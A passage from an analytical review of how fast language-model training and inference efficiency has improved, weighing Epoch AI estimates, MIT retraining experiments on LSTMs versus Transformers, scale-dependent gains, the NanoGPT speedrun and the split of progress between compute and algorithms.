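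Extrapolating from their fits, Ho and colleagues estimated that software progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute. This figure is much less certain than the yearly rate, because small differences in that rate compound over nine years. A halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000, while one every 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the 95 per cent interval give about 190 and 17 million.

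Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues found no improvement of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that the extrapolation ignores scale-dependent improvements. Their result therefore doesn't imply that a developer could apply 2023 methods to a tiny 2014 budget and get a model that would once have needed 22,000 times as much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found a total gain of only about eightfold at very small scale.

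### Estimates from newer models

Developers of recent language models usually report scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks, but the best models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and the expected score depends on the difference between them. Because many of the 179 models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same one.

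They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability that a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models, each trained by one developer at several sizes with the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e¹·⁷⁷, or about 6, each year.

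The estimate is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, and k is uncertain because each family contains only four models. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4 times a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12 and progress of 20 times a year. With statistical error included, the range across the three families is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the low LLaMA 3.1 value, but they could not explain it and had no strong grounds for excluding it.

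*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured performance by METR's time horizon instead. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with about the same slope in both. The paper used this relationship to estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 per year.

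Scher used the fixed-score method on models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his trust in each line gives about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

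Ho reviewed these studies in a 2026 post for Epoch AI. His best guess was that training efficiency grows 10-fold a year when all training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he added that his numbers might change from day to day.

| Source | Measure of performance | Fall in training compute each year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet at image recognition | 1.7 times | None |
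| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy at image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 times | 1 to 50 (95%, across families) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 times (median), 20 times (overall guess) | 2 to 200 (80%, overall guess) |
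| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgement from several studies | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Even the narrower intervals in the table may understate the uncertainty. Ho's 2026 post gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study, after an update to the data.

Later studies estimate faster progress for language models, but this is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later studies also capture some gains from post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within the 2024 study's data by splitting the models into earlier and later groups at different years. Progress was usually slightly faster in the later group, but the difference was pronounced only when the split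 was at the start of 2017.

### When developers with better software use different amounts of compute

In the 2024 study's equation, software quality is the same for all developers in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be literally true, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good methods in 2025. If differences between developers were unrelated to the size of the training run, they would only make the estimate noisier. But companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

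Suppose two companies train models in the same year, and the one with better methods also uses ten times as much training data. The study records how much training data each model used but not the methods, so its fitted equation attributes the whole gap in performance to data. Applying the equation to the whole period then credits too much of the improvement to larger training sets and understates software progress.

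The bias can also go the other way. A company whose better methods put it in the lead may see no reason to pay for a larger training run, while a rival with worse methods uses far more data to keep up. The rival's extra data then seems to achieve very little, so the fitted equation underestimates the effect of data and the study overstates software progress.

Whitfill finds it plausible that software quality and the amount of data are correlated, either positively or negatively. To see how much this could distort the estimate, he simulated results using the real dates and data set sizes from the 2024 study, with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies between developers.

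He also found a hint that the estimate is too high. In experiments where researchers kept the algorithm fixed and varied the data, β, the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls as data grows, was about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from published models. They divide by β to calculate d, the exponent for the yearly improvement in data efficiency, so if the true value of β is 0.37, they overstated d about ninefold. Correcting it would lower d from about 0.9 to 0.1, and data efficiency would improve by only about 10 per cent a year instead of 2.5-fold.

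A correction of that size would remove most of the software progress in the study, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80 per cent of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where competing scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart. Their fit also implies that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, which is almost exactly what earlier experiments at OpenAI had found, so it shows little sign of bias when compared with those experiments.

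In his 2026 post, Ho accepted that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that software was improving severalfold a year, partly because different approaches had all produced similar rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's point applies to almost any estimate from published models.

The *Rosetta Stone* study offers a better answer, because it estimates k from model families whose software is the same by design. It also allows a rough test of the bias. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 20 times a year from an ordinary regression on compute and date, which is open to Whitfill's objection, and 6 times a year from the family method. The regression's exponent is about 1.7 times as large. If bias explains the whole difference, it exaggerates software progress, but by far less than a factor of nine. Even this is uncertain, because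 the LLaMA 3.1 family alone also gives 20.

The fixed-score method has a similar problem. The first company to reach a score may have used mediocre software and a lot of compute. When a company with better software reaches the same score with much less compute, efficiency appears to jump, though the better methods might already have existed. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, suspected that this explained Scher's high estimates. He pointed to the largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers he thought had made up for inefficient methods with compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 times a year and the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought removing two models had changed the weighted average a lot.

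### Sparse data, undisclosed compute and tuned benchmarks

Each of Scher's lines passes through very few points. One line, based on six models released within seven months, implies that compute requirements fell 30,000-fold a year. Another, based on two models released five weeks apart, implies a fall of only 2.1-fold a year. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the fixed-score method, their results also varied widely, from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. In an extreme example they give, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as one month's progress would give a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. Medians limit the influence of such results, but they can't make up for the missing models.

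Many of those models are missing because companies no longer say how much compute they use. Scher included only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely", which excluded several important ones. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and Scher thinks it plausibly used less compute. If its compute had been public, the line would have started lower and fallen less steeply. Shah would usually expect such gaps to make estimates too low, so the direction of the error is unclear.

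Published compute figures can also leave out some of the compute behind a model, because researchers normally count only the final training run, even if the developer used a larger model to produce the training data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, but only because someone had already trained BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate, and including them lowered it only from 6 times a year to 5. Disclosed distillation therefore doesn't explain the fast rates in that study, though undisclosed distillation could explain part of them.

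The gap is widest for post-training, which became much more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho reports that too little public data exists on post-training compute to work out a trend. His review includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, but that is a single jump, not a yearly rate. The only yearly figure he lists is a threefold gain from Anthropic, which described the figure as informal and gave no reasoning.

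Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks without making them equally better at other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by dividing benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those on which a leading developer had reported a score and those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, while the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large as 0.12, so they found no clear sign of tuning, although developers may also have tuned their models to benchmarks on which they never reported scores. Tuning exaggerates the rate of progress only if it increases over time, because a constant advantage would raise every model's score without changing the trend. Shah thinks later models probably are more heavily tuned, and Ho makes only a small allowance for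 this.

Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids several of these difficulties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to calculate that this improvement corresponds to software progress of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison doesn't need a long chain of record-holding models, and it measures what a fixed amount of compute could achieve at two dates, which is closer to what the software-only argument requires. However, it covers only one pair of models and one benchmark.

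### The compute needed to run a model

All of these estimates concern training efficiency, which can change independently of the inference efficiency that limits the number of automated researchers. Training compute depends on the model's size and the amount of training text, while the compute needed to run the model depends on its size and how much text it produces. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text. Training then takes twice as much compute, but running the model takes half as much per word. If it performs as well as the original, inference efficiency has doubled and training efficiency has halved, even though the developer has used no new ideas.

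Developers make this trade deliberately. Tadepalli cites an estimate that they can cut inference compute about tenfold by increasing training compute between tenfold and a hundredfold. Reasoning models make the opposite trade possible. They produce long chains of working before they answer, so a developer can reach a given score with less training compute but more compute each time the model runs. Shah argued that training compute is therefore no longer a good measure of the compute a capability requires, and gave this as one reason to think that Scher's method exaggerates progress.

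*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Tadepalli summarizes, provides the main estimate of progress in inference efficiency. It tracks the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Price is an indirect measure of efficiency because it also reflects profit margins and cheaper hardware. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they divided out hardware improvements, which they put at a factor of about 1.3 a year, prices fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the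 score.

The inference estimate of 3.2 times a year is close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists both alongside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Tadepalli treats the similar training and inference figures as agreement between two ways of measuring efficiency on a fixed task. His own estimate of about 2.5 times a year gives half the weight to the inference figure and divides the other half among three estimates based on training. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because training and inference efficiency need not improve at the same rate and the studies cover different periods. The pre-training study covers 2012 to 2023, and the price study behind the inference figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

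The price study is also limited as evidence for the software-only argument. Dividing out hardware prices doesn't remove savings that came from longer training runs or from distilling larger models. A company can keep using extra training compute to make models cheaper to run while its total compute is growing. With a fixed stock of chips, it has to take that extra compute from its experiments or from the automated researchers already at work.

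## Experiments that retrain old and new designs

Published models differ in size, data, budget and the skill of their developers, and statistics can only partly separate the effects of these differences. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an old design and a new one themselves on the same data and measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same loss.

Researchers compare old and new designs in two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they take a modern design, swap one component for its older equivalent and train the model again. If the altered model needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the modern component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. In a scaling experiment, they train each design at many sizes to see whether the gap between the designs changes as compute grows.

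Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT retrained both old and new designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold without identifying the innovations behind it, and the MIT group wanted to find them.

### Replacing one component at a time

The ablations used a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer dates from 2017 and is the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

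| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization (rescaling that keeps training stable) | After each block of the network to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | Layer normalization to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
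| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning rate schedule | Between three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once (activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule) and found that together they had improved efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the individual gains. For the whole path from the best designs before 2017 to the modern Transformer, they measured a factor of 7.9, compared with an expected 21.7.

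They attribute this to the parts of a modern design being suited to one another. An old part does worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car, so swapping in one old part at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

The size of this effect depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 for the four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55, but 5.9 for the whole path, even further from 21.7.

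Three other improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature. They found gains of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the earlier gains gives a 76-fold gain, about 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

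### Why a gain can grow with compute

The scaling experiments offer an explanation for most of the shortfall. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer compares each piece directly with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. The MIT group trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text.

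They then looked at reducible loss, which is the loss minus the part that no model could remove (they set this at 1.9). For each design, reducible loss fell as a power of compute, which makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

Different slopes make the gain grow with compute. Suppose the old design's reducible loss is a₁ × C^(−b₁) when it uses compute C, and the new design's is a₂ × C′^(−b₂) when it uses compute C′. The two models perform equally well when

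a₁ × C^(−b₁) = a₂ × C′^(−b₂)

Solving for C′ shows that the new design needs compute proportional to C^(b₁/b₂). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so it is proportional to

C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every size. With slopes of 0.067 and 0.093, the exponent is 0.28, and every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the Transformer's advantage 1.9 times larger. The measurements fit this. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times more compute than reaching 3.4.

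The components in the table behaved differently. A Transformer with the four changes reversed had a slope of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the slope. The gains from these changes therefore appear roughly constant.

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice, assuming the Chinchilla study's equation was correct. The waste is small for the sizes Kaplan's group studied and grows for larger runs.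 It is unclear how many developers followed the older advice, so this part of the estimate is hypothetical.

Extending both results to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
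| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or innovations missing from the list might explain the rest. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same method gives a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years.

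Much of the commentary on this work quotes older totals. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes 21,400-fold for a period ending in 2025. The later end date explains part of the difference in the second figure, but revisions this large also show that small changes in the fitted curves can change the total a lot.

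The total also depends on which design's compute is held fixed. The derivation above fixes the LSTM's compute, while the 3,360-fold figure fixes the Transformer's and is the factor by which an LSTM would need more compute to match it. Fixing the Transformer's compute gives a larger exponent, b₂/b₁ − 1. On the published curves for the LSTM and the older Transformer, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a Transformer could match it with about 240 times less compute.

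### The same models measured against two references

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old design researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models.

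Suppose an LSTM would need 1,000 times as much compute to match the first year's model. The Transformer's advantage grows with model size, so the LSTM would need 1,630 times as much to match the next year's larger model, and about 2,660 times as much the year after. Efficiency measured against LSTMs therefore grows by 63 per cent a year. An ordinary "dense" Transformer uses the whole network for every piece of text. If the mixture-of-experts gain is constant, a dense Transformer would need twice as much compute in each of the three years, so efficiency measured against it doesn't grow.

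Both measurements are correct. The developer gets more out of each unit of compute than it would with an LSTM, and that advantage is increasing. But the developer has discovered nothing new, so all of the increase comes from larger training runs. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concludes that Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every eight months is mostly an artefact of its method. His conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiments, which show that growing compute could have produced most of the measured trend but don't reproduce the estimate from the models that Ho and colleagues used.

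The example assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage of 2, which is probably the assumption that most needs revising. Forethought points to two studies of how the advantage changes with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of about 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute. If that is right, the developer's models would also show yearly progress relative to dense Transformers, again without any new discovery, and the scale-dependent share of past gains would be higher than 88 per cent.

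### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting innovations by how their benefits change with scale. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but does little good, or even harm, at low compute. They call the rest compute-independent.

They first estimated gains from the papers that introduced each innovation. They put the Transformer at 20 to 50, mixture-of-experts at 7 to 11, and sparse attention, which compares each piece of text with only some of the earlier ones, at about 5 to 7. They classed all three as compute-dependent. Rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they classed as compute-independent, were each worth about 1.7. On these figures the largest gains need scale, but the estimates are rough. The 11 for mixture-of-experts, for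 example, comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which differed in many other ways.

The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. Multi-query attention, one of the changes they tested, reduces the memory a model needs to run.

| Change | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
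| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

This is weak support for dividing advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent classes, though Sanderson and colleagues take it as confirmation. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The compute-dependent changes improved, but only to about break-even, so the experiment never reached a size at which they helped. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training.

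The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. With sparse attention it reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542. By the paper's definition that should mean a gain above 1, but the paper reports 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, by a smaller margin. Correcting the error would probably strengthen the case for compute dependence, but the inconsistency makes the numbers harder to rely on.

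In this experiment, the combined gain from the three changes was almost the product of their individual gains, unlike in the MIT ablations. At the smaller size, the individual gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. At the larger size, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. The interaction effect may therefore be specific to certain components, or to the way Gundlach and colleagues measured it.

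Counting operations can miss real speedups. FlashAttention makes attention faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory, while performing about the same number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain was therefore close to 1, even though it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The MIT group observed the Transformer's advantage growing from about 8 to 29, far short of 352 or 3,360. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extended the curves to a 2023 run that used at least ten thousand times more. An LSTM that matched a 2023 Transformer would need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, over a million times more than any run in the experiment, and nobody has a reason to train one.

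Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still passed through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. (Without tying the curves to those measurements, the range is implausibly wide, from 17 to 2.16 million.) Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout the range from 485 to 35,860, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the estimate of 3,360.

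Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that loss fell faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, which supports the MIT result. Several other studies found that design barely affects the slope and that the data affect it more.

Tuning is another weak point, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. In one check, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without the recommended amount of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. They used the better setting, but there may be other improvements of that size that no one has found. Researchers also long thought the SGD optimizer was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that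 nearly closed the gap. If better tuning helped LSTMs equally at every size, the Transformer's advantage would be smaller but would grow just as fast with size. If it helped large LSTMs more, the slopes would be more alike, and the extrapolated gain would fall sharply.

All the models also worked with only 128 pieces of text at a time, so the experiments can't measure gains from methods that let models handle long documents. Byrnes thinks these methods are probably very important, but he found no way to quantify their effect.

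The experiments held the training data constant, partly because a model's loss on one collection of text isn't comparable with its loss on another. The allowance of up to a factor of three for better data comes from a comparison of web datasets, most of which were within a factor of three of one another. The value of data improvements may also rise or fall with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

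These studies don't cover post-training, which is responsible for much of the improvement in language models since 2023. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is strongly scale-dependent. The technique reinforces successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. The 88 per cent figure therefore describes how well models predicted text up to 2023, and extending it to the abilities of current models would be a guess.

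### The GPT-2 speed record

If most progress depended on growing compute, the compute needed to train a model of fixed size should have fallen only slowly. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers a test. Contributors try to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using fixed data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds.

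The starting point in 2024 was already much faster than OpenAI's original training run in 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates that the total speed-up since 2019, on the same hardware, is 707-fold. This seems to contradict the idea that progress is slow at small scale, and a July note by METR (2026) cites the figure as reassurance that many more efficiencies remain to be found.

Slightly more than half of the 707-fold speed-up, on a log scale, comes from using fewer operations. Whitfill estimates that the number of operations fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30 to 40 over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from running the chips more efficiently, for example by using less precise arithmetic and FlashAttention. This saves money on chips, but the gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100 per cent of its capacity.

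In the 2026 post *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also analyzes the speedrun and finds the same reduction in operations, 1.61 times a year. His total cost reduction is much smaller, at about 75-fold, because he estimates that better use of the chips contributed only about 2.5-fold. He gets most of that 2.5-fold figure by comparing what GPT-2 cost to train in 2019 with what a copy cost in 2024, after allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations. He warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the two totals may not conflict.

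Another widely quoted figure combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware and better data. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that the cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. Byrnes roughly guesses that this is the product of a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from data.

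Even the reduction in operations is faster than the ablations would predict. Gundlach calculates that the innovations in his paper should have produced a 2.85-fold gain at this scale between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's average pace implies a nearly 7-fold gain. The comparison is rough, since that average covers 2019 to 2026 and contributors achieved nearly all of the measured savings after May 2024. He attributes the gap partly to tuning for the competition and partly to innovations that his paper missed. The second explanation matters more because it means a list of well-known innovations understates what many small improvements can achieve together at a fixed size.

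Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of these improvements are unlikely to work in larger models. But when contributors applied the methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the speedrun's model, the gains were only slightly smaller. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted the Muon optimizer, which a contributor invented for the speedrun.

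The speedrun is less informative about whether people can discover such improvements without growing compute. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the 31-fold speed-up to techniques that contributors took directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to new inventions. On a log scale, more than half of the gain came from work that others had already done, in a field whose compute was growing several-fold a year. New ideas account for a third of the records since January 2025, compared with one of the first twenty.

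## How recorded progress divides between compute, algorithms and data

### Growth in compute

Training runs grew while AI software improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times.

Most of that growth came from higher spending, as training costs rose 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023 (90 per cent interval, 36 to 66 per cent). Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth, although the figures cover different years. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in compute, and better chips account for the rest.

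The shares of growth in purchased AI compute that come from higher spending and from better chips change from year to year. After inflation, buyers spent about 3.1 times as much on AI chips in 2024 as in 2023 and got 23 per cent more performance per dollar. In 2025 they spent only 1.6 times as much as in 2024 but got 91 per cent more performance per dollar, because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips made up most of the spending. Better chips therefore accounted for about 15 per cent of the growth in purchased compute in 2024 and 57 per cent in 2025. These figures use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads don't reach.

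The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, and an item from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. Performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, so better chips account for roughly a third of the 3.3-fold growth. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the stock grows threefold, each record run has to use a larger share of the world's chips or last longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

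### Turning growth rates into shares

The same count of doublings can divide progress between compute and software. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Fourfold growth is 2 doublings and threefold growth is about 1.6, so compute's share is 2 out of 3.6, or 56 per cent. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess from 2026, effective compute grows 40-fold and compute's share falls to 38 per cent.

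Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is enough to change whether compute or algorithms contributed more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold growth for training compute and 2- to 6-fold growth for efficiency. Compute's share is 70 per cent if efficiency grew 2-fold and 47 per cent if it grew 6-fold.

This calculation assumes that compute and algorithms would each have had the same effect without the other. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they wouldn't:

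C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. In this example, better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them.

| | Compute of 1 | Compute of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Algorithms of 10 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose that raising compute and algorithmic quality tenfold each increases capability a hundredfold, but the better algorithms have no effect until compute grows. If compute grows first, each contributes a factor of 10, so they share the credit equally. If the algorithms improve first, capability doesn't change until compute grows, so compute gets all the credit. Real algorithms are less extreme, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, so no single percentage describes its contribution.

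### Published splits

In a 2024 study of language models that had become both larger and better, Ho and colleagues estimated that software progress was 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate that notable models' compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates attribute 59 per cent of the total progress to compute. This split covers how well models predicted text up to 2023 and excludes post-training.

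*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes some post-training and gives software a slightly larger share. It estimates software progress at 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year, this implies that software supplied 44 to 48 per cent of the growth in effective compute behind longer time horizons. The 95 per cent interval around the software estimate widens that range to about 30 to 70 per cent.

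A share of this kind doesn't measure what would happen if compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in the same paper that developers find better algorithms only by using compute for experiments. Under that assumption, halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon, even though software accounts for nearly half of the time horizon's growth. When they add research staff as a second input, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent.

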